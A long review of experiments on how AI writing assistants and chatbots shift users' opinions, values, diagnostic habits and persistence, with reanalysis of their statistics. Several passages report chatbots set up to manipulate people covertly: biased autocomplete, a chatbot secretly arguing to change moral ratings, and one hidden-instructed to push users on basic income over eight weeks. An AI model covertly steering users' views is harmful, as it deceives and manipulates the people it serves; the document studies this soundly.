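On a scale from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"), people who had used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group. That is about the same as if half of them had moved one step, for instance from 3 ("not sure") to 4. The fixed list of arguments had a weaker effect.

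In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal or conservative, depending on the topic. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives the example of a participant who typed "In my view", to which the AI added that the death penalty should be illegal because the US constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment.

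The researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how much each person changed. People who wrote with the assistant moved towards its position and the control group did not move, so opinions were probably not shifting that way already. As in the 2023 study, the survey came straight after the writing, so the shift may have been brief.

### Why the warnings failed

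About three quarters of the participants with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and most denied that it had influenced them. In the 2023 experiment, people were especially unlikely to notice a bias they shared. Only 10% of those whose view the assistant supported called its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose view it contradicted.

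Williams-Ceci and colleagues therefore expected that telling people about the bias would protect them. In the second experiment, they warned some participants before the writing and told others immediately after it, but neither reduced the shift. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested a similar warning with ordinary, unbiased assistants. They told some of their 669 writers that AI tends to make political opinions look more extreme, but this had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own.

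Warnings do help in some other settings. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, which was less persuasive when people had heard that it leaned towards the opposing party. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, a general warning about AI errors made people less likely to repeat an AI's mistakes when they later classified cases alone.

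The difference may be that a person arguing with a chatbot knows which arguments are the chatbot's, and a person classifying a case can check the AI's answer against the case. But autocomplete finishes a sentence that the writer has begun. A warned writer knows that the suggestions lean one way, but by the time she answers the survey, she may not know which of her reasons she would have thought of anyway. This is a guess, since the experiments did not test why the warnings failed.

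### How writing could change the writer's mind

Suppose a parent with no firm view on standardised testing accepts an AI's suggestion that tests give every child the same chance. Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible explanations for why the parent's opinion might then move towards testing. She may infer from what she has written that she favours testing (self-perception). She may feel uneasy at having written something she doubts, and adjust her opinion to match (cognitive dissonance). Or reasons for testing may now come to mind more easily than reasons against it, because she has just been thinking about them (biased scanning).

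The AI may also frame the issue for her. If every suggestion concerns fairness, she may come to judge testing by its fairness and never consider how much teaching time it takes up.

The weaker effect of the fixed list suggests that new information doesn't fully explain the shift in opinions. Copying doesn't seem to be necessary either, because opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of users who accepted no suggested words. Those users chose to accept nothing, so they may have differed from the control group to begin with. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If the same was true here, the users who accepted nothing started out further from the AI's position, and comparing them with the control group would tend to understate the shift.

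The researchers' conclusion became more cautious between preprint and publication. In the preprint, they attributed part of the influence to people putting biased viewpoints into their own writing. In the published abstract, which appears in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, they conclude only that easier access to the biased information does not fully explain the effect. That caution seems right, because live suggestions differ from a list in several ways at once. They arrive when the writer is stuck, fit her half-finished sentence and keep coming.

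*A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance*, which didn't involve AI, found that people who wrote an essay against their own opinion afterwards held different attitudes from people who wrote a neutral one. How much choice they had about writing it made no significant difference. Cognitive dissonance should be stronger when people choose freely, since a person acting under instructions has an excuse. Self-perception should also be stronger, because an essay written to order is poor evidence of what its author believes. Biased scanning doesn't depend on choice, so it fits the result best, though people may respond differently to an AI's suggestions than to an assignment.

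To study the writing process, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026, *Reactive Writers*) interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a biased assistant, using replays of each session to prompt their memories. They also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. They argue that people writing with autocomplete ask themselves whether they agree with the suggestion instead of what they think. One interviewee said, "For me, suggestions are more like a default."

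The AI's suggestions could change what people wrote about even when they agreed only weakly or disagreed. One person had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, harassment and mental health because they "weren't wrong". Another wanted to argue against a suggestion, and so still wrote about the AI's topic.

The session records fit these accounts. Writers took about 31% of their text from the AI but saved only about 7.5% of their time, apparently because they spent much of the session reading suggestions. The topics they covered followed those the AI suggested, even after Bhat and colleagues accounted for the text that writers had accepted directly. This is good evidence that suggestions steer what people write about, but the link to their later opinions is less certain. A study could test that link by having participants list every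 reason they can think of on both sides before the survey.

### Ordinary assistants and a shared style

Most professionals use assistants that nobody has told to take sides, but these assistants also favor one side. *DOCKET* (2026) tested language models on writing public comments about proposed US regulations. Only 5.1% of the models' claims opposed the proposal, compared with 30.4% of claims in human comments.

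Whether AI makes writing more or less opinionated depends on the task. Röttger and colleagues had 1,501 British adults write opinion paragraphs, then gave their views to Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT to write up. Readers thought the AI versions came from people with more extreme opinions (by 4.5 points out of 100) and more confidence (by 7.8 points). But *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that heavy use of a language model increased by 68.9% the proportion of essays that took no side on whether money buys happiness. A possible explanation is that assistants strengthen opinions they are given but avoid supplying their own.

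Mor Naaman, a co-author of the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. Röttger's participants had also written their own thoughts first, yet they preferred the AI's paragraph in 63% of cases. About half the time, they said this was because it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. They may have been right, or they may have begun to adopt the AI's version of their opinion. Surveying their views afterwards would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

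The evidence on style is clearer. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to email their boss asking for two weeks' leave. About half wrote unaided, and the rest received short suggestions from GPT-4o, which had no instruction to favour either culture.

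Essays by Indian and American participants were more alike when written with the AI, both within each country and between the two. Indians' writing shifted more towards Americans' unaided style than Americans' writing did towards Indians'. For example, one Indian participant writing unaided about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family, while another, writing with the AI, mentioned lights, sweets, new clothes and "family gatherings". No Indian participant writing unaided chose sushi as a favourite food, but it appeared in three essays written with the AI, which often suggested it.

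The email is the closest of the four tasks to professional writing. A simple statistical model correctly classified the writers of unaided emails as Indian or American 82.9% of the time. For emails written with the AI, its accuracy fell to 60%, barely better than the 55% it would have reached by always choosing "Indian". Only 65 emails were written with the AI, but the drop was large. Corrected grammar does not seem to explain the convergence, since the AI reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

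This convergence may arise partly because AI changes weak writing most. In Röttger's study, AI made the writers who had seemed least confident appear 18.3 points more confident, but added only 2.6 points for those who already seemed confident. Neither study asked people to write unaided again afterwards, so we can't tell from them whether anyone acquired a new style.

### From volunteers to professionals

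Specialists would probably resist a biased assistant better than the volunteers did, at least within their specialty. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose a topic on which few people had entrenched views, and people who already know what they think have little need to infer it from their own writing. One of Bhat's interviewees, a trained writer, found the suggestions irritating throughout because they rarely fit the direction of the piece.

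Professionals may also keep AI away from the substance of their work. *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025) reports interviews with legal experts, one of whom used AI for grammar, tone and persuasion but not for legal drafting. Another valued it as a way to "double check your work with no bias", much as most volunteers thought their slanted suggestions were balanced. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) summarises research in which people whose writing was mainly about content resisted AI help with planning but welcomed it for putting ideas into words. But wording is hard to separate from substance, since a doctor putting a diagnosis into words has to decide between "pneumonia" and "likely pneumonia".

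Accountability could weaken or strengthen AI's influence on what writers think. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people may edit more carefully when their jobs depend on the text. A lawyer who must answer to a judge will look for false statements, but she may not notice when true statements are selected or arranged in a slanted way. Signing the document could even strengthen the effect. If people infer their opinions from what they have written, they should treat a signed brief as better evidence of what they believe than an anonymous post.

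These one-off experiments didn't measure the effects of repeated use. Two of Bhat's interviewees said that after about four sentences they began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end, while others became steadily more annoyed. A doctor who signs AI drafts every day has far more time to develop either reaction.

Templates probably weaken the effect on opinion, because a doctor who leaves a standard sentence in a discharge letter has no reason to take it as her own view. But they make uniform wording more likely, because one change to a template reaches everyone who uses it.

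*PolicyPad* (2025) comes closer to professional co-writing. In its workshops, groups that included mental health specialists drafted policies for how AI models should behave, and they accepted every policy statement the system suggested. One participant liked the suggestions even when they "weren't necessarily dead on", because they prompted ideas for other statements. The system generated suggestions after participants had edited a model's response, so participants may have accepted them partly because they matched what participants already wanted. The study did not compare participants' later views with those of people who had drafted without suggestions.

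Repeating the autocomplete experiments with professionals would also require a survey that measures standards of practice rather than opinions on issues like fracking. A study could randomly assign doctors to drafts with more or less hedging, then ask them to rate how acceptable it is for a colleague to write "has pneumonia" when the evidence is uncertain.

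## Do an AI's errors and habits stay in people's judgement after it is removed?

In experiments, people who worked with an AI that repeatedly made the same kind of mistake often kept making it after researchers removed the AI. The tasks had right answers, so researchers could identify the habit a person had picked up more precisely than they could with the opinion surveys in the writing experiments. But the tasks were artificial, and the researchers tested people within minutes of removing the AI.

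### A mistake that outlasted the AI

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reported the original experiments. Participants looked at simulated tissue samples, each a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells, and decided whether the patient had an invented disease called Lindsay Syndrome. A sample was positive if most of its cells were dark. A simulated AI labelled every sample correctly except those with 40% dark cells, which it always called positive. Half of the participants learned the rule with the labels swapped, so for them the AI's mistake was to miss the disease.

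In one experiment, 199 people classified 60 samples, either with an AI's labels or alone, and then all classified 25 more alone. The AI users misclassified 35% of the 40%-dark samples while they could see the labels and 18% after the labels were removed. People who worked alone throughout misclassified 5% to 6%.

In another experiment, with 197 people, those who used the AI first hardly recovered, misclassifying 37% with its labels and 33% after the labels were removed. The other participants worked alone first and misclassified only 7%, but this rose to 37% when the AI's labels appeared, so doing the task well unaided beforehand did not protect them.

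Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, repeated the test with 86 medical students, who might take a diagnostic task more seriously. They randomly assigned half the students to work with the AI and half to work alone, without telling them how accurate the AI was or giving feedback on their answers. After 60 samples, all the students classified 25 more unaided. Five of these had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so the rule gave no answer.

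| Samples | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| 40% dark: errors while the AI's wrong label was in view | 35% | 1% |
| 40% dark: errors after the AI was gone | 26% | 1% |
| Other samples with a right answer: errors while the AI was in use | 0% | 1% |
| Other samples with a right answer: errors after the AI was gone | 0% | 2% |
| Equal numbers: chose the answer that fitted the AI's bias, after it was gone | 76% | 39% |

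About three quarters of the gap on the 40%-dark samples remained after the AI was removed. The students also extended the AI's mistake to the ambiguous samples, which the AI had never labelled.

Vicente and Matute had offered two explanations for such errors. People may need time to start looking carefully again after relying on the AI's labels, or they may have learned a new rule from it. Inattention can't fully explain the errors. A sample with 60% dark cells should be about as hard to judge as one with 40%, so inattentive people should get both wrong at similar rates. But in the experiment with 197 people, those who had just lost the AI misclassified 33% of the 40%-dark samples and only 1% of the 60%-dark ones.

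It is less clear how much of this would happen in a hospital. Keith Dreyer, of the American College of Radiology's Data Science Institute, told Scientific American that the premise of the 2023 experiments "is not consistent with medical imaging". A radiologist weighs many features of a scan and has spent years learning what disease looks like, while the participants had practised one rule on a dozen samples, so her threshold may well be harder to move. Vicente and colleagues argue instead that if an AI can mislead people on a task they do almost perfectly alone, it might mislead them more on a difficult one, where its errors are harder to notice.

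Limited evidence suggests that practising clinicians can pick up an AI's habits. Vicente and Matute's later paper, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, describes a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians repeatedly saw a model's predictions and unintentionally changed how they made decisions. Kwong and colleagues believe that the clinicians had intuitively worked out the criteria behind the predictions. The study involved real clinicians, but a single case study is weak evidence that the predictions caused the change.

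### One shifted threshold could explain both effects

The medical students who had used the AI did much worse on one kind of sample and slightly better on the rest. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that a single shifted decision threshold could produce both results, although they look like two separate effects, a bad habit and a little extra skill.

The AI classified samples with 40% dark cells as positive for the disease and samples with 30% as negative. Its threshold was therefore effectively about 35%, although the rule set it at 50%. A student who learned from the AI might adopt a threshold between the two.

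Suppose a student's impression of the share of dark cells in a sample varies around the true share with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The table shows how often she would call each kind of sample positive if her threshold were 50% and if it had dropped to 45%.

| Dark cells in the sample | Right answer | Called positive, threshold 50% | Called positive, threshold 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
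| 30% | Negative | under 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 40% | Negative | 2% | 16% |
| 50% | None | 50% | 84% |
| 60% | Positive | 98% | 99.9% |

With the lower threshold, the student wrongly calls many more of the 40%-dark samples positive and leans strongly towards "positive" on the ambiguous ones. She also no longer misses the occasional 60%-dark sample. Her ability to tell mostly dark samples from mostly light ones hasn't changed, because her impressions are as precise as before.

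The real results don't fit a shift of the same size in every student. The AI group made more errors on the 40%-dark samples than the lower threshold in the table implies (26% against 16%) but leaned less on the ambiguous ones (76% against 84%). This pattern could arise if some students adopted most of the AI's rule, some adopted part of it and some ignored it.

The students had read the rule and passed a practice test, yet many of them then applied a different rule. Something similar could happen if a drafting system regularly wrote "has pneumonia" where a doctor was trained to write "probable pneumonia". But the experiment measured only what the students did. Nobody asked them whether a sample with 40% dark cells ought to count as diseased, or whether they would correct a colleague who said it did.

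### Counting students instead of answers

When Vicente and colleagues tested whether the differences could be due to chance, they treated every answer as a separate piece of evidence. For the 40%-dark samples after the AI was removed, that meant 215 answers per group, five from each of 43 students. But a student who has adopted the AI's rule will probably get all five wrong, so her five answers provide little more evidence than one would. Counting them separately makes the results look more certain than they are, which is why Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues decline to rely on the published significance tests.

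The 2023 data suggest that answers clustered strongly within people. In the experiment with 197 participants, those who had lost the AI misclassified an average of 33% of ten samples that were 40% dark. If everyone had had the same 33% chance of error on each sample, the standard deviation of individual error rates would have been about 15 percentage points, but it was 38. Evidently some people got nearly all of these samples wrong while many others got nearly all of them right.

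The main finding for the medical students holds even on the most pessimistic assumption, that each student's five answers count as only one. The gap between 26% and 1% is then still more than three and a half times its standard error, and so is the gap between 76% and 39% on the ambiguous samples. The evidence for a benefit on other samples is much weaker. The control group's 2% error rate there amounts to about a dozen mistakes in 645 answers, and two or three careless students could have made most of them.

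### Knowing that the AI makes mistakes

Many people copied the AI's mistake even though they knew the AI could be wrong. Vicente and Matute asked participants whether they had noticed errors in its advice, and 58% of the AI users in one experiment and 81% of participants in the other said yes.

Warning people beforehand seems to help somewhat. In the first experiment of *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 175 students did the same task. The researchers told some that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and told the rest nothing. Once the AI was gone, the three groups misclassified 7%, 13% and 19% of the 40%-dark samples respectively. This order is consistent with the idea that stressing errors makes people more careful, but these differences were not statistically significant. The three groups leaned towards the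 AI's answer on the ambiguous samples to a similar extent.

The students who were told nothing copied the AI most, even though their estimate of its error rate, 22%, was closer to the true 17% than the other two groups' estimates. They apparently knew the AI made mistakes but may not have known which of its answers were wrong. In a later experiment in the same paper, people who had been warned still made more errors than people who had never had the AI's help.

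Mistakes that people absorb from an AI could also be passed on to later AI systems. Vicente and Matute note that medical AI usually learns from records of past human decisions, including systematic misdiagnoses. If doctors pick up those misdiagnoses from the AI, their new decisions will reinforce the pattern in the records used to train its successor. Glickman and Sharot studied such feedback loops between people and AI in perceptual, emotional and social judgements. Vicente and colleagues cite that work as evidence, from different tasks and participants, that people take on an AI's biases.

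### Does feedback teach people to judge better?

The medical students in the previous study never learned whether their answers were right, and feedback might have corrected them. Cabitza and Vicente (2026) compared three ways of giving medical students AI advice in a simulated diagnostic task. One group saw only the advice, another also saw how confident the AI was, and a third learned after each case whether they and the AI had been right.

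All the students then diagnosed 70 cases unaided. In 30 of these, the answer depended on a hidden criterion that the students' known criteria did not cover. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data for the 221 students in these three groups and report the following accuracy:

| Unaided cases | Advice only | Advice with confidence | Advice with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden criterion (30 cases) | 48.0% | 46.2% | 55.8% |
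| Known criteria (40 cases) | 78.3% | 80.1% | 74.2% |
| All 70 cases | 65.3% | 65.5% | 66.3% |

Cabitza and Vicente interpret the higher score on the hidden-criterion cases as a sign that feedback helped students learn. But every such case in this experiment was positive, so a greater readiness to answer "positive" would also have raised the score.

The results for the other cases fit this alternative. Compared with students who saw only advice, the feedback group got about 2.3 more of the 30 hidden-criterion cases right and about 1.6 fewer of the 40 known-criteria cases, a net gain of less than one case out of the 70. A laxer threshold would produce such a trade-off, as long as the known-criteria cases included enough negative ones. Real but incomplete learning might also produce it, if students had begun to notice the hidden criterion but applied it too widely. To distinguish between these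 explanations, a study would need to include negative cases that look like the hidden-criterion ones and test whether the feedback group also called those positive.

The groups may also have differed from the start, because the researchers assigned students by birth month instead of at random. Birth month probably has little to do with diagnostic ability, though the two could be slightly related, for instance through a student's age within a school year. The advantage of feedback over plain advice is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.5 to 15.1 percentage points.

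Even if feedback corrects a threshold picked up from an AI, professionals often get no feedback. A radiologist may eventually learn from a biopsy whether a suspicious scan showed cancer, but doctors have no test for whether "likely pneumonia" was suitably cautious, and lawyers have none for whether a brief conceded too much. Colleagues may correct them instead, but they may be using the same AI.

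### Giving up sooner

An AI can also leave people less willing or less able to do the work, without teaching them any wrong rule. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 1,222 participants in total. Some participants could ask GPT-5 for help with a series of problems, and the others worked without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor wrong answers cost them money.

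| Experiment | Solved after AI use | Solved in control group | Skipped after AI use | Skipped in control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap between the AI and control groups in the original fractions experiment is probably larger than the AI's real effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants in the AI group could solve three by copying the AI's answers. The exclusions removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so the remaining control participants were probably better at fractions to begin with than the remaining AI participants.

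The repeat experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. It also gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions that was later removed, so both groups lost something. The gap in problems solved was 6 points, down from 17, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. The reading experiment, which also had a pretest and a sidebar that was later removed, found a clear difference in skipping. The evidence that people solved fewer problems is more consistent than the evidence that they gave up more often.

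How people used the AI may matter. In the repeat fractions experiment, the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% among those who had asked for hints. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The few who reported not using it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group. An unused AI in a sidebar is unlikely to have improved their arithmetic, so they were probably more able or motivated than average, despite similar pretest scores.

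A classroom experiment by Bastani and colleagues, which Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also reanalysed, gives weaker evidence of lost skill. High-school students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot scored about 5 points out of 100 lower on an unaided exam minutes later than those who practised without AI. The study had only 44 classrooms, so the drop could be due to chance. A version of the chatbot set up as a tutor raised practice scores by 36 points but made no detectable difference to exam scores.

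GPT-5 had the correct solutions to the fraction problems, so people did worse afterwards without having absorbed any systematic error. The medical students, by contrast, made almost exactly one kind of mistake and were otherwise nearly perfect. More practice without the AI might restore effort or skill, but it would do little for someone confidently applying the wrong threshold, who would need to see borderline cases with their correct answers.

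In professional work, giving up early could be hard to tell apart from demanding more evidence. A radiologist who gives up early on difficult scans and reports them as normal will miss disease, and her record will look as if she had started to demand more evidence before calling a scan abnormal. The time she spends on each scan might reveal the difference.

People who put in less effort may even come to believe that less is enough. Liu and colleagues suggest that when an AI finishes tasks in seconds, people's sense of how long a task should take shifts, and unaided work starts to feel unreasonably slow. A lawyer who used to spend an hour checking citations might come to think of ten minutes as thorough. Her standard of adequate care would have changed, even if she could still do the full check as well as ever. The experiments did not measure how long people thought work should take, but researchers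 could easily ask them before and after they use an AI.

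## Do the changes fade or build up with time?

Most experiments so far, including those on biased autocomplete, tested people within minutes after they used an AI. The few with longer follow-ups had mixed results. A shift in values after an even-handed chat was gone by the next task, but beliefs that an AI had weakened through argument were still weaker two months later. It is less clear whether small shifts add up, because none of these experiments gave people the same default many times a day, as professional tools do.

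### A shift in values that lasted minutes

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas. In one, a man had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where his partner was happy. Participants had AI help only with their second dilemma, which 150 of them discussed with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The chatbots' instructions named no values and told them never to recommend an answer.

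After each dilemma, participants completed a standard questionnaire about their values. Those who had chatted now gave more weight to their own interests relative to other people's. Compared with the group that read the summary, they had shifted by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the chatbot. After the third dilemma, which took about six minutes, the difference was close to zero for all three chatbots.

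Roughly a third of this narrowing happened because the comparison group moved. People who had chatted had not fully returned to their original values, but by then the comparison group had drifted about as far without a chat. The third dilemma was also new, so a lasting change in how people thought about the job offer might not show up in their answers after a dilemma about a family quarrel. With only 50 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a small remaining effect.

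AI could also make a profession more uniform without changing its average view. Rahman and colleagues found little sign of this. The chats did not bring people closer to a common ranking of values. People's advice reused words and ideas from their own chats, but it did not become detectably more similar from person to person.

By the third dilemma, people who had chatted did differ less from one another in how strongly they favoured some values over others. Relative to the comparison group, this variation had fallen by 39% of its original level. But the drop became clear only after the average shift had disappeared. That timing is odd for an effect of the chat, so the result needs replication. In the essays about Diwali and favourite foods, writing converged while people had AI suggestions. The dilemma experiment gives little reason to think that such convergence would outlast the suggestions.

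### Two weeks after a persuasive chat

Directive chatbots seem to have longer-lasting effects, although the best-known evidence has a serious weakness. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. Two of the acts breached professional standards: a judge taking a criminal case although he is friends with the defendant, and a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly.

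After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot tried to change their rating without telling them, and for the other four it chatted about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Participants rated each act again immediately afterwards, and 47 of them rated the acts again about two weeks later.

| What the chatbot did | First rating | Just after the chat | Two weeks later |
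|---|---|---|---|
| Argued that the act was worse | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Argued that the act was less bad | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Talked about something else | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that the effect lasted and even strengthened, though the further change after the first day was small enough to be due to chance. The larger problem is that the chatbot argued for leniency when the first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5.

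A rating reflects partly a person's usual view and partly a passing mood or a careless reading. Someone whose usual rating is 6 may happen to give an 8, and her next rating will then probably be lower whether or not she talks to a chatbot. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Because the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, it pushed ratings in the direction they would have tended to move anyway. The control ratings in the table don't show this tendency because they mix high first ratings, which tend to fall, with low ones, which tend to rise.

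Regression to the mean could have a large effect. The average first rating was about 6. Suppose that, without any persuasion, ratings ended up 70% as far from that average after two weeks, which is plausible, though the study doesn't report the actual figure. Ratings that started at 7.5 would then fall to about 7.05, and those that started at 3.2 would rise to about 4.0. Regression alone would produce more than half of both changes in the table.

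Teng and colleagues address this in a supplement by separating the control acts with high first ratings from those with low ones. Just after the chat, the ratings the chatbot had targeted had changed, but neither group of control ratings had. This supports an immediate effect. However, participants may simply have remembered the number they gave five minutes earlier, in which case regression to the mean would appear only later. The control chat also gave them no reason to think about the act again, and a neutral discussion of it might have moderated some extreme ratings without any persuasion.

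Over the next two weeks, control ratings that had started above 5 fell, while ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted and that regression to the mean did not explain it. But the lasting effect is the gap between persuaded ratings and control ratings that started equally high, and that gap narrowed if only the control ratings fell. They do not report how much of it remained. Choosing the chatbot's side at random for every act would have avoided the problem.

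Participants also rated how severely each offender should be punished. Overall, these ratings shifted slightly towards the chatbot's position just after the chat, but the shift was no longer detectable two weeks later. Likewise, a doctor who comes to see a colleague's unhedged diagnosis as less serious may still correct it.

### Two months after a correction

Stronger evidence of a lasting change comes from an experiment that used AI to correct false beliefs. For *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, Corbett and Tangen (2025) recruited 375 people who held misconceptions about psychology, such as the idea that we use only 10% of our brains. A third had a short conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued against the misconception they believed most strongly. Another third read a textbook-style passage on the same topic, and the rest chatted with the AI about something unrelated.

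The table shows how strongly people believed the misconception, from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"), among those who answered every survey.

| Group | Before | Just after | 10 days | Two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI argued against the belief | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Textbook passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Unrelated AI chat | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

People whose beliefs the AI had challenged kept most of their initial change, but the gap between them and people who had an unrelated chat shrank. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues estimate that it narrowed from 36.6 points to 20.8, after adjusting for initial beliefs and including people who missed a follow-up. Only 6.0 points of that 15.8-point reduction came from the challenged group moving back toward its old belief. The other 9.8 points, or 62%, came from the unrelated-chat group becoming more sceptical without any correction.

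That share is uncertain because a fifth of the unrelated-chat group missed the two-month survey. Under other assumptions about what those people believed, it ranges from 39% to 64%. Regression to the mean may again explain part of the group's decline, since the researchers tracked the misconception each person had rated highest. It matters less here than in the Hong Kong study because the researchers selected beliefs the same way in all three groups.

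The AI conversation's advantage over the textbook passage was much smaller, and Corbett and Tangen report that it had faded by two months. In the reanalysis, the advantage was 9.8 points initially and 8.2 at two months, with no detectable change. The original test may have missed the remaining advantage because it used fewer participants and stricter criteria.

The correction did not spread to other misconceptions. People's average belief in the 15 misconceptions that the AI had not discussed changed by about the same amount in all three groups. This limits what we can learn from the study about professional norms, which have to apply to new cases, as a doctor's standard for writing "likely" does. The medical students who copied an AI's error did apply it to new samples, but the researchers tested them only minutes later. In these experiments, the effects that lasted for weeks involved the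 same acts or beliefs that people had discussed with the AI.

### Repeated use over four weeks

Repeated use could build skill or erode it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed those items with a GPT-4o chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items alone.

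The chatbot raised people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they were using it. But their accuracy on new items right after using it was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before they used the chatbot, also fell by 6.8 points from the first session to the last, but that drop could easily be due to chance.

Every participant used the AI, so these results don't establish that it weakened their judgement. People may have become bored, or the later items may have been harder. Rani and colleagues suggest that fatigue or short-term dependence on the chatbot contributed, and that people partly recovered between sessions. Start-of-session scores are therefore the better measure of lasting change, and they show neither a clear decline nor any improvement.

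Accuracy declined almost entirely on fake items and hardly changed on genuine ones. If people had simply become more willing to call items real, they should also have recognised more of the genuine ones. The pattern looks more like people became worse at telling real from fake, made less effort or faced harder fakes.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the largest and longest of these experiments. They built a general-purpose chatbot resembling ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for their own purposes. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 1,422 people to a version secretly instructed to argue briefly against the person's view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever a conversation touched on topics such as jobs, money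 or automation. The others kept the ordinary chatbot.

After eight weeks, the covert version had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations towards the side it argued (95% confidence interval about zero to 0.069). At the end of the study, 632 people who had used the ordinary chatbot were assigned to one openly persuasive conversation about basic income. That conversation shifted their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, the covert version shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted them by 21.

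As in the Hong Kong study, the side this chatbot took depended on what people already thought. But Velez and colleagues scored the comparison group the same way, so regression to the mean should affect both groups equally.

The effect seems to have been small mainly because people rarely encountered the argument. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's version of the chatbot, which raised the figure to 60% by the end. Over the eight weeks, people in the covert group had an average of only 1.2 conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side.

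The rarity of covert mentions only partly explains their weaker effect. Assuming that the instruction affected only people who encountered its argument, Velez and colleagues estimate a shift of 0.068 standard deviations among them, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Covert mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. People whose earlier conversations suggested more opportunities to raise the topic later heard the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

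The effect may also have faded between mentions. The covert version shifted attitudes by 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the final survey, and by 0.059 among those with an opening in the previous seven days. A brief effect from each mention would explain this difference, but people who discuss money or work every day may also differ from others in how open they are to the argument.

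Weekly surveys found no sign that the effect was growing. Their estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 standard deviations, and none differed reliably from zero. This is evidence against a large build-up, but each estimate had a standard error of about 0.02, so the surveys could have missed a gradual rise from zero to 0.034. Velez and colleagues cancelled a survey planned for four weeks after the study ended because the initial effect was so small. We therefore don't know how long the effect of either the covert argument or the open conversation lasted.

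A side experiment on the same platform measures fading better. Before the main study, the researchers randomly assigned users to a chatbot that argued social media is good for mental health or to one that gave a balanced account, and paid them to discuss the subject with it. They then removed both chatbots' instructions but kept asking users the same five questions. The table shows how much further the one-sided chatbot had moved people towards its position than the balanced one had.

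| Weeks since first survey | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | About 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift (standard deviations) | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

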